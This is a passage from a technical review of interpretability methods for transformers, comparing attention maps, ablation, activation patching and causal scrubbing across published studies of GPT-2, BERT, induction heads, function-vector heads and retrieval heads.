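Distributed alignment search trains v so that the patch has the intended effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) showed that such a patch can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

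A tiny network illustrates the problem. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it equals x. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input, but its weight is 0. Changing the second would change the output, but it is always 0.

An input of 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching activity from the second input into the first, along the direction that points equally along the first two units, adds 2 to each of them. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works because variation in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one, though it can look as if the patch has found where the network stores its input. Patching either of these units alone has no effect.

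Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained directions to carry the position of the names in IOI sentences and measured how much patching lowered the logit difference. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the average preference reversed.

| Location | Trained direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
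| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that later components can't read eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. A trained direction could have an even larger effect when random matrices replaced the MLP's weights, so finding an effective direction through training is poor evidence that the MLP stores the information. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. The full version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), argues that such misleading directions should exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

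Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion because they regard it as a fact about how networks represent information. They also show that the check can reject a correct answer. In the tiny network, patching the third unit, which determines the output, changes the output from 1 to 5. Without the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gives only 1.8.

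The same arithmetic gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the check penalises the correct one more. If the remaining vectors are rescaled to length 1, both patches give 5. Either way, the check can't tell which direction is correct in this network. But the network has only one output, so every direction has the same readable part, unlike in GPT-2's MLPs.

Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. The two teams therefore agree that this direction doesn't explain the model's behaviour, but disagree about whether it would have misled a careful researcher. Whichever team is right, a direction needs further checks if it appears to carry information when the component containing it, here the whole MLP, does not.

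Using their stricter measure, Wu and colleagues found that patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reversed the choice in about 70 per cent of cases. Patching any single head in that layer reversed none, and patching S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 together reversed less than 20 per cent. They conclude that the position signal is spread over many heads. They may be right, but their measure counts only reversals, so a head that moves the logit difference halfway scores zero.

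### Carrying a computation into another prompt

Restoring a head's activity in the same prompt can show that the head matters there, but not what its activity represents. If the activity carries an instruction such as "add", copying it into a prompt for a different task should make the model add there too.

Quirke tested this on the Qwen heads whose removal damaged answers to clock-time problems. A simple classifier could decode information about the task from the selected heads' activity. After an ablation, restoring the leading head's activity at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage, compared with 6 per cent at the answer positions.

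But as the discussion of ablation noted, the head did not carry a specific instruction to add. Copying its activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable. A control patch, from a problem requiring the same computation as the target, raised it even more, by 1.338, or a factor of 3.8 in probability. Other candidate answers also became more probable, so the patch probably carried general information about the prompt. The head's position in the first layer supports this explanation, because its input there contains little more than the words themselves.

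Patching the other heads and sets of heads in Quirke's main comparison, which came from three models, also failed to transfer a computation. In some cases the patch did almost nothing, and in others the controls had an effect similar to the patch's.

The result doesn't rule out such a state. The full test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type and did not examine MLPs or larger groups of heads working together. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a state known to be there. Adding a known task vector raised success from 26.7 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt specified a different task. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a patch did override the instruction, but only one of three training runs had produced a compact state to patch. The method might therefore miss a state that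 a large model uses when the prompt gives a competing instruction.

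## Maps, ablation and patching applied to the same model

A researcher who applies only one method to a head can't tell how much of the result comes from the method rather than the head. A few recent studies have used two or three methods on the same components, mostly in models small enough to test every head.

### Two heads with equally concentrated attention

TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that reads table rows with known outcomes and predicts the outcome of a new row in one pass. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied the three heads in each layer that move information between the columns of a row. In their simpler test, a row held three random numbers a, b and c, and the outcome was a × b + c.

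Gupta and colleagues summarised each attention map by its entropy, which is 0 if a head puts all its attention on one position and 1 if it spreads its attention evenly. Each head could attend to four positions, so an entropy of 0.22 roughly corresponds to 94 per cent of the attention on one position and the rest split equally among the other three. They then ablated every head in every layer, and patched every head using a contrasting input in which they had shifted b. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with layers counted from 0.

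| Head | Entropy in layer 0 | Largest ablation effect | Largest patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.228 (layer 13) |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.196 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.228 (layer 6) |

Heads 0 and 2 in layer 0 look the same when measured by entropy. But ablating head 2 had the largest effect in the experiment, while ablating head 0 had almost none. In the patching results, all three heads look about equally important, and head 2 matters most in layer 6.

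Entropy measures how narrowly a head attends, but not where it attends or what it writes. Gupta and colleagues did not look at which positions the two heads attended to, so the full maps might have distinguished them. They conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Head 0 is good evidence that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary seems doubtful. On a harder task, head 1's entropy never fell below 0.63 in the layers they measured, yet ablating it in the last layer still had an effect of 0.035, about half of head 2's largest effect.

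### The level of a signal and its contrast

Why would ablation single out layer 0 for head 2, and patching layer 6? Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, gives a simple account of how the two methods differ. Suppose a head adds p to some score on the clean input and q on the contrasting input. Leaving aside any response from later components, the score in the contrasting run changes by

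- −q if a researcher deletes the head's contribution
- p − q if a researcher patches in its clean activity

Ablation therefore measures the size of the head's contribution on one input, and patching measures how that contribution differs between two inputs. A head that adds 10 on both inputs has an ablation effect of 10 and a patching effect of 0. If the head adds 4 on the clean input and nothing on the contrasting input, then in the contrasting run its ablation effect is 0 and its patching effect is 4. Khemais proves that neither effect limits the size of the other.

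Ablation and patching can also lead to opposite conclusions about redundant heads. Suppose a positive score means "yes", and two heads each add 3 on the clean input and −1 on the contrasting input, so the contrasting run scores −2. Patching either head's clean output into the contrasting run raises the score to 2 and flips the decision, so each head looks decisive. Ablating either head leaves the score at 3 in the clean run and −1 in the contrasting run. Neither decision changes, so each head looks dispensable, even though no other component has compensated for its loss.

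This probably explains the results for head 2. Ablating it in layer 0 removes everything it supplies to the 17 later layers, including what is the same for both inputs. Patching it there restores only what the shift in b changed, and later heads can still read the shifted b from the residual stream. By layer 6, the head's clean output reflects six earlier layers of clean computation, so patching it restores more. Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

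Gupta and colleagues' harder task, predicting the square of the sum of 50 numbers, exposed two other problems with patching. First, restoring head 1's clean output in the last layer moved the prediction in the wrong direction, by 25.5 per cent of the gap between the two runs. Clean activity can evidently clash with the corrupted activity around it. Second, the gap could be too small to give a reliable measure. When they replaced 25 of the numbers with random ones, positive and negative changes cancelled and the average output hardly moved (a gap of 0.05, against 1.81 when they shifted ten numbers by the same amount). The share restored is a fraction of this small gap, so it could look large while varying unpredictably between random seeds.

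They also patched the entire residual stream, one layer at a time, and recovered about 100 per cent at every layer. This result was guaranteed because everything after a layer depends only on the stream that leaves it, so it does not support their interpretation that the information is widely distributed.

### Requiring heads to pass both tests

Since ablation and patching measure different things, a researcher can choose heads that score well on both. Li, Khargonekar and Shen did this with Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). Their prompts contained long runs of two symbols, such as 50 of one and 150 of the other, and they measured how the counts changed the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct. They scored each set of heads on how much of this effect disappeared when they ablated the set,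 and on how closely patching in average activity from the opposite count reproduced the effect.

For one ordering of the symbols, ablating a single head removed 91 per cent of the count effect, and patching it reproduced 97 per cent. For random heads from the same layer, the figures were about 2 per cent for ablation and 5 per cent for patching. When the other symbol came first, ablating twelve heads removed only 66 per cent of the effect, and patching them reproduced 76 per cent.

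A good result on one ordering also did not guarantee a good result on another. Li and colleagues chose sets of eight heads for one ordering and patched them in the others. The scores ranged from 0.89, close to a perfect match, to −0.84, much worse than no patch. However, eight heads chosen using only symbols mattered in ordinary English. When the model had to decide which of two claims more reports supported, ablating those heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

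### Blocking a route, then swapping what it carries

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) tested one route through a model in two ways. They trained ten-layer transformers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit in position D, counting from 0 on the right. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 whether D is 0 or 1. Three training runs averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on new combinations of N and B.

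One way to find the digit is to calculate N / B^D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The model seemed to do this, because a linear readout recovered N / B^D from the residual stream at the token for D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This result is consistent with the model calculating N / B^D at that token and attention carrying it to the answer.

Darade and Thorat first blocked attention from the answer positions to the token for D. With all ten layers blocked, accuracy fell to 32.06 per cent, so the route clearly matters. They then blocked the layers cumulatively, starting from either end:

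| Layers blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

Layer 1 makes the largest difference in both directions. The later layers seem unimportant when the early ones are intact, but accuracy was still 73 per cent without layers 0 and 1, so the later layers must be able to supply part of the same information. A researcher who blocked only layers 4 to 9 would have missed this.

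Blocking shows that something on the route matters, but doesn't identify it. As with any knockout, some of the damage may also come from attention shifting to other tokens. In the second test, Darade and Thorat left the route open and, for the answer positions only, replaced the keys and values at D with those from another problem, the donor. If the route carried N / B^D, a donor with a different N should change the answer, but donors with a different N or a different B never did. When only D differed, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84 per cent of the time.

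So the answer positions take D from this route, and the quotient that the readout recovered there does not determine their output. A sparse version of the model kept about 28 per cent of the possible connections between positions and still had 93.40 per cent accuracy. It brought N, B and D to the answer by mostly separate routes. The readout was misleading partly because the quotient was easy to decode even in untrained networks.

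The swap replaced keys and values together, so it can't separate a change in where the answer positions attended from a change in what they received. Darade and Thorat also counted exact answers, so they could have missed small shifts in the scores when N or B differed.

### A case where the map was a good guide

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The training text consisted of triplets in which a "parent" took one of two values at random and two "children" each matched it with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The three tokens came in random order, so a model that had seen one or both children had to infer the parent from its effects.

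In every model, one layer's attention was sparse, concentrated on a few positions, and the other's was diffuse. The sparse layer was the first in 31 models and the second in 14. To test which layer mattered, Mohammadpour and Franke took two sequences whose final triplets differed only in the latest token and copied the attention output at that token from one run to the other. Patching the sparse layer recovered much of the difference in the model's output. Patching the diffuse layer recovered almost none, and patching both recovered no more than the sparse layer alone. The part of the residual stream that bypassed attention carried 0.469 of the difference, and that part and the sparse layer together accounted for all of it.

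Several features of these models made the map reliable. Each layer had only one head, so no other head in the layer could do the same job. The sparse head's pattern depended only on position, so a map from one text described the others too. The token labels were accurate because the vectors at those positions had mixed very little with those at other positions. The sparse head took roughly equal contributions from the two tokens seen so far, which already encoded the evidence. The diffuse head averaged over many earlier triplets, which were irrelevant to the current one.

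Even here, the map showed which layer combined the evidence but not how the model turned it into a probability. Much of that conversion happened in the final normalisation, which amplified the signal when two children agreed. Patching also can't show whether the diffuse layer supplies something constant that the model needs. Attention doesn't have to be sparse to matter, since Wen and colleagues trained models to match brackets with completely uniform attention.

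### Attention from answers to reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and attention maps seem an obvious way to check whether they use it. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. The models' accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about ten percentage points when they skipped the working. To find out how the models used the working in their answers, the researchers picked out the ten heads in each model with the most attention from the answer to the working.

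Most of these heads were in the middle layers. Their maps often showed a diagonal line, as successive parts of the answer attended to successive parts of the working. Zhang and colleagues called them reasoning-focus heads. Some heads in early layers also scored highly, but only because the working is long. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens and 900 of them are working, the working gets 90 per cent of the attention regardless of its content.

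One attention map suggested why a model made an algebra mistake. The model wrote "C is 0" and then simplified an expression to 6r² − 4r, dropping the constant −24. Averaged over all heads, attention at "C is 0" went mostly to nearby words, but one reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the constant with the r³ term. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have blocked that head's attention to the remark and checked whether the model still wrote "C is 0".

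Zhang and colleagues did run interventions on a different task. The model answered questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and they paired each question with one that reversed the answer, such as the same question about a hexagon. At the token where the model's working stated the result, they replaced the residual stream with the one from the paired question. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the output fully matches the paired question's, the effect reached about 0.5. They describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but the two answers are roughly tied at 0.5.

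The patches show that the answer depends partly on the stated result, but they are much weaker evidence about the reasoning-focus heads. The effect moved from the working to the end of the answer in the middle layers, where most of those heads are, though the patches replaced everything at a token and never a single head. The effect was stronger when the working and the answer used the same formatting tag before the result, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may have copied the result. But they had found little overlap between induction heads and reasoning-focus heads, so heads other than the reasoning-focus ones may have moved the answer.

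### Attention scores compared with suppression

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared an attention-based measure of each sentence's importance with two causal measures. They used 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

1. **Attention.** They looked for "receiver heads", whose attention from later sentences concentrates on a few earlier ones, and scored each sentence by the attention it got from these heads.
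2. **Suppression.** They blocked all attention to a sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.
3. **Resampling.** They had the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compared the results, using only the continuations that replaced the sentence with something different in meaning.

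The rank correlation between attention and suppression was 0.19, and between attention and resampling 0.22. Both are weak, but the two causal measures correlated with each other at only 0.20 overall, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because suppression is meant to measure direct effects while resampling includes everything that follows from a sentence. Resampling is also noisy, and suppression puts the model in a state it never met in training. The 0.19 correlation therefore can't be due entirely to flaws in attention as a measure.

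A sentence's position in the text also affects its attention score. Later sentences share attention with more earlier ones, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the sentences that follow, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues excluded pairs fewer than four sentences apart, which only partly corrects for these effects.

They also ablated the receiver heads and, as a control, other heads from the same layers. The intact model solved 64.1 per cent of a set of problems. Removing 256 receiver heads reduced this to 48.8 per cent, and removing 256 control heads reduced it to 52.7 per cent. The difference between the two groups was well within the margin of error. The gap was clear only when they removed 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads (27.7 against 37.3 per cent). Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the experiment doesn't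 show that they matter because of the sentences they attend to.

It also doesn't show that these heads serve reasoning in particular. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by their importance to reasoning after subtracting their importance to other text. This ranking differed from the ranking by general importance no more than reasoning rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean ablation of five "reasoning heads" lowered accuracy on competition problems from about 60 to about 50, as did mean ablation of five heads from the base model's circuit.

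Other researchers have used attention scores without the causal measures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) identifies important sentences by receiver-head attention alone. With correlations near 0.2, such a score may pick out the right kinds of sentence on average, but it is poor evidence about any single sentence. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) similarly found that attention from the final answer was informative over many examples but varied with the length and structure of the reasoning. Discarding steps with low attention did worse than a method that learned from the scores.

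Attention maps and interventions agree better about broad categories of text. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) studied models that search for information over many steps. The models attended mostly to their own earlier reasoning, although the search results contained far more tokens. Hiding old results often didn't reduce accuracy.

### The methods side by side

In the table, route patching means replacing what one component or position receives from another, as in path patching or the swap of keys and values at D. The first control in the last column reveals the false positive, and the second reveals the false negative.

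| Method | What the researcher observes or changes | Claim it can support | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Observes a head's weights in a normal run | The head drew on the vector at this position, with this weight | A bright cell with a very short vector, as at many sinks | A dim cell with a long vector, or information that arrives in several steps | Multiply weights by vector lengths; patch every position, including dim ones |
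| Attention knockout | Blocks attention between chosen positions | The output depends on information passing directly between them | Damage from attention that shifts to other positions | Another layer or head carries the same information | Block unrelated connections in the same layers; block more layers, from both ends |
| Ablation | Replaces a component's output with zero, an average or its value on an unrelated input | The model needs this output, given the replacement and the rest of the network | Damage that any disturbance would cause | Other components do the same job or compensate | Ablate random heads from the same layers; ablate likely substitutes together |
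| Activation patching | Copies a component's activity from a contrasting run | The component can carry a difference between the two inputs to the output | General disruption, or a pathway that is normally dormant | Information that both inputs share | Patch from a donor that should leave the answer unchanged; try other contrasts |
| Route patching | Copies activity along one route only | This route carries a particular kind of information | A donor that changes the answer for an unrelated reason | A second route carries the same information | Use donors that differ in one respect at a time; patch several routes together |

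Any method that ranks heads also needs a control test where it should find no effect. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) ranked 1,600 heads by how much ablating each one affected a model's decisions about medical notes. Where the model had no decision to make, the same procedure still classed 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful, even after a standard correction for multiple tests.

### What to conclude when the methods disagree

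A disagreement between methods counts as a finding only if they tested the same thing. The attention and patching results at position 31 in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* don't really conflict, because the low attention weight came from a single head, while the patches replaced the whole residual stream at a position, which every head can read.

If ablating a component has a large effect and patching it has none, the component may supply something the model needs for both inputs. Patching between inputs that differ in another way can test this. The ablation may also have caused general damage, which ablating random heads from the same layers would reveal. If patching has a large effect and ablation has none, other components probably carry the same information, and ablating them together should break the behaviour. If it doesn't, the patch may have worked through a route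 the model doesn't normally use.

If a head's attention map is bright but neither ablating nor patching the head has an effect, the map is weak evidence that the head matters, though redundancy could still hide its contribution. If only the map and one intervention are available and they conflict, the intervention is better evidence about causes, but only for the inputs, replacement values and measure that the researcher used. Counting the methods that suggest a head matters is a poor way to decide whether it does, because two methods can give the same result for the same bad reason. For example, ablating a first-layer head and patching it can both disturb nearly everything that follows.

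## Published cases in language models

Researchers named several well-known attention heads after patterns in attention maps, then tested the heads with interventions, sometimes years later. The tests supported some names and showed that others applied more narrowly. The original papers had often claimed less than a reader might infer from their figures.

### BERT heads that link objects to verbs

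In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues drew the attention of individual BERT heads as lines between words. In one head, the lines ran from direct objects to their verbs. To find out how regular such patterns were, they treated each of BERT's 144 heads as a parser that needed no training. For each word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention. They compared these predictions with the grammatical relations annotated in a collection of Wall Street Journal articles.

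A head can score well on this test without responding to grammar, because grammatically related words are often next to each other. Clark and colleagues therefore compared the heads with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
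| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Clark and colleagues claimed that particular heads match particular relations, but denied that any single head captures the grammar of a whole sentence. In response to Jain and Wallace's argument that attention doesn't explain predictions, they said that they wanted to find out what BERT had learned, and that a head that tracks a relation is worth knowing about even if BERT doesn't always use it. They did not claim that BERT relies on these heads to understand a sentence, though a reader who sees neat lines from objects to verbs may well conclude that it does.

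Their claim held up in a second study. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) tested a larger version of BERT, with 384 heads, and a control copy with random weights. The best head linked objects and verbs correctly 86.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.5 per cent for a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance and 12.9 per cent for the random model. For adjectives and nouns, the best head was only about five percentage points better than the fixed-distance baseline.

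Htut and colleagues also built a complete parse from each head's map by finding the tree with the largest total attention weight. Even though they gave the method the correct root of each sentence, the trees were not much better than those made by attaching each word to its neighbour. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads but no head that parses whole sentences. Grammatical information seems to be spread over many maps. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on all the maps and a set of standard word vectors, it found the right parent for 77 per cent of words, compared with 58 per cent from word vectors and distances alone.

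### Disabling and pruning the interpretable heads

Neither study removed a head, but *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) did remove heads with a related pattern. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average weights of 0.201 and 0.209 on such links. This is weak evidence by itself, because some heads will always have the highest averages, and Kovaleva and colleagues described the evidence as limited.

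They then disabled heads by making all their attention weights equal, so that a head still passed on information but could no longer select it. Disabling either of the two heads did not lower accuracy on any language task tested, and they concluded that BERT does not rely on this information once trained for those tasks. In some other cases, disabling a single head improved the score by up to 1.2 percentage points.

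The result is evidence against reading those two maps as explanations of BERT's answers, but it isn't conclusive. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two heads separately, so one may have covered for the other, and the tasks may not have required the information. They also did not single out the object-to-verb head that Clark and colleagues had described. When they searched for heads linking verbs to subjects, the candidates attended to neighbouring words, and the researchers couldn't tell the two patterns apart.

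The best evidence that syntactic heads matter comes from translation models. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate from English, each with 48 heads in the encoder. They called a head syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation at least 10 per cent more accurately than always choosing the word at a fixed distance. They called other heads positional because they nearly always attended to an adjacent word.

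To prune an English-to-Russian model, Voita and colleagues multiplied each encoder head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the removed heads. On news and similar text, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. On film subtitles, keeping just four heads lowered it by 0.25. The syntactic and positional heads were pruned last, and a model with 17 heads still had every function the researchers had identified.

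The functions were evidently useful, but the test is weaker evidence about particular heads. As pruning continued, some functions moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The surviving heads are the ones most useful to the retrained model, which may not be the ones the original model relied on.

### Why BERT attends to separators

The most conspicuous feature of BERT's maps was the attention to separators. In layers 6 to 10, separators received more than half of all attention, though they made up only about one token in 64. Clark and colleagues first considered whether separators collect a summary of each passage for other heads to use. If so, heads should attend from the separators to the whole passage, but more than 90 per cent of the attention from separators went to themselves or other separators.

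Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to a separator when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, the object-to-verb head attended to separators mostly from words that were not nouns. This fits the weak effect of attention to separators on BERT's predictions, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues later found at separators. Clark and colleagues were right to interpret BERT's largest attention weights as a sign that its heads were doing little.

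### How an induction head finds its place

Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "D", "urs" again. A pair of heads in different layers can predict "ley":

1. A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at the first "ley" now contains the information that "urs" came before it.
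2. At the second "urs", a later head forms a query that matches positions preceded by "urs". It therefore attends to the first "ley".
3. The later head's OV circuit copies what it finds there and raises the score of "ley".

The later head is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where it must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. If the sequence has 50 tokens, position 60 repeats position 10, so the head attends from position 60 to position 11. It attends 49 positions back from every token in the second half, which produces a diagonal stripe on the map.

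The stripe shows where the head attends, but not whether it copies the token or how it found the position. Olsson and colleagues report evidence in GPT-2 of another mechanism that would produce the same stripe. In this mechanism, an earlier head retrieves the *position* of the previous "urs", and the induction head attends to the next position.

### Causal scrubbing of the induction mechanism

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the three-step account in a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Its researchers identified two induction heads and a previous-token head from attention maps. They measured the model's loss only after tokens where induction tends to help.

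Replacing the induction heads' output with their output on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so these heads contribute to the predictions. The next test, causal scrubbing, replaced every input that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant. A hypothesis scores 100 per cent if the loss stays at 0.160 and 0 per cent if it rises to 0.213.

Under the simple hypothesis, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and their keys depend only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back. Each row after the first refines the hypothesis in the row above.

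| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| For the queries, three first-layer heads act as if they attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
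| The previous-token head has certain exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Using three tokens lets the induction heads match "D" followed by "urs", which is more specific than "urs" alone. The exceptions in the last row include places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after quotation marks and after "a" or "an".

The refinement about three first-layer heads also shows how a map can mislead. These heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, so their maps vary a lot from text to text. But in this model's first layer, all copies of a token have the same value vector, so these differences hardly change a head's output, which is almost the same as if it had always attended to the current token.

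The induction heads therefore do roughly what the stripe suggests, but the simple account of how they find the right position is incomplete. Olsson and colleagues had already written that more complex induction heads match more than one preceding token. When the Redwood researchers asked some of that group to guess the simple hypothesis's score, their guesses were roughly right. The 35 per cent score is evidence mostly against the textbook diagram, and it comes from one very small model. A less specific hypothesis can also score higher. For example, leaving the previous-token head and the three other heads untouched recovered 91 per cent but did not explain how those heads work.

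### Induction heads as the source of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues also made the much larger claim that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th.

Across dozens of models, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same period. Neither change occurred in models with one layer, which cannot form the two-head mechanism.

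The timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could depend on something else the model learns at that point. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous token:

k′ⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. With this change, a single head can match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. Changing the architecture is an intervention, so the result is better evidence than the timing, but it shows only that induction is enough to produce the improvement.

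"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports ablations of individual heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The paper describes the ablations in small models with MLPs as only suggestive, and it includes none for the largest models. For those, it gives a few examples, such as a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that attended from a translation to the matching words of the original sentence. It calls the overall case for large models "preliminary and indirect evidence".

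According to Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), many researchers by then regarded induction heads as the key mechanism of few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Few-shot learning is a narrower ability than the one Olsson and colleagues had measured. A model can get better at predicting a long novel because names recur, and still fail to infer a task from ten examples.

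### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task demonstrated by the examples in a prompt, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score by running the model on repeated random tokens and averaging the head's attention weight from each repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. To score heads for function vectors, they used patching. They inserted a head's average output on prompts for a task into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

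Few heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads. In seven models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores are related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20 per cent of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found, but less than removing function-vector heads. When they kept the induction heads that were also in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, removing other induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads in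 models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot prompts but chose induction heads from attention maps of random tokens. Using separate tasks to select and test the heads reduces this advantage but probably doesn't remove it. However, the advantage can't explain why removing the remaining induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

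The order reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the difference between early and late loss. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. The original claim still has some support on this measure, but the popular version about few-shot learning fails in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

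Induction heads may still matter for how few-shot learning develops. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of these started with high induction scores that later declined, but no induction head started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating a finished model cannot test this, so they suggest removing induction heads during training.

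### Retrieval heads, tested from the start

Wenhao Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used attention to find a new kind of head and masked those heads in the same study. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco.

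"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" (Wu et al., 2024) measures how often attention heads copy from a needle, a short passage inserted into a long text, when the model answers a question about it. It counts a head as copying a token when the token the head attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the one the model is generating. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. In every model studied, only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1.

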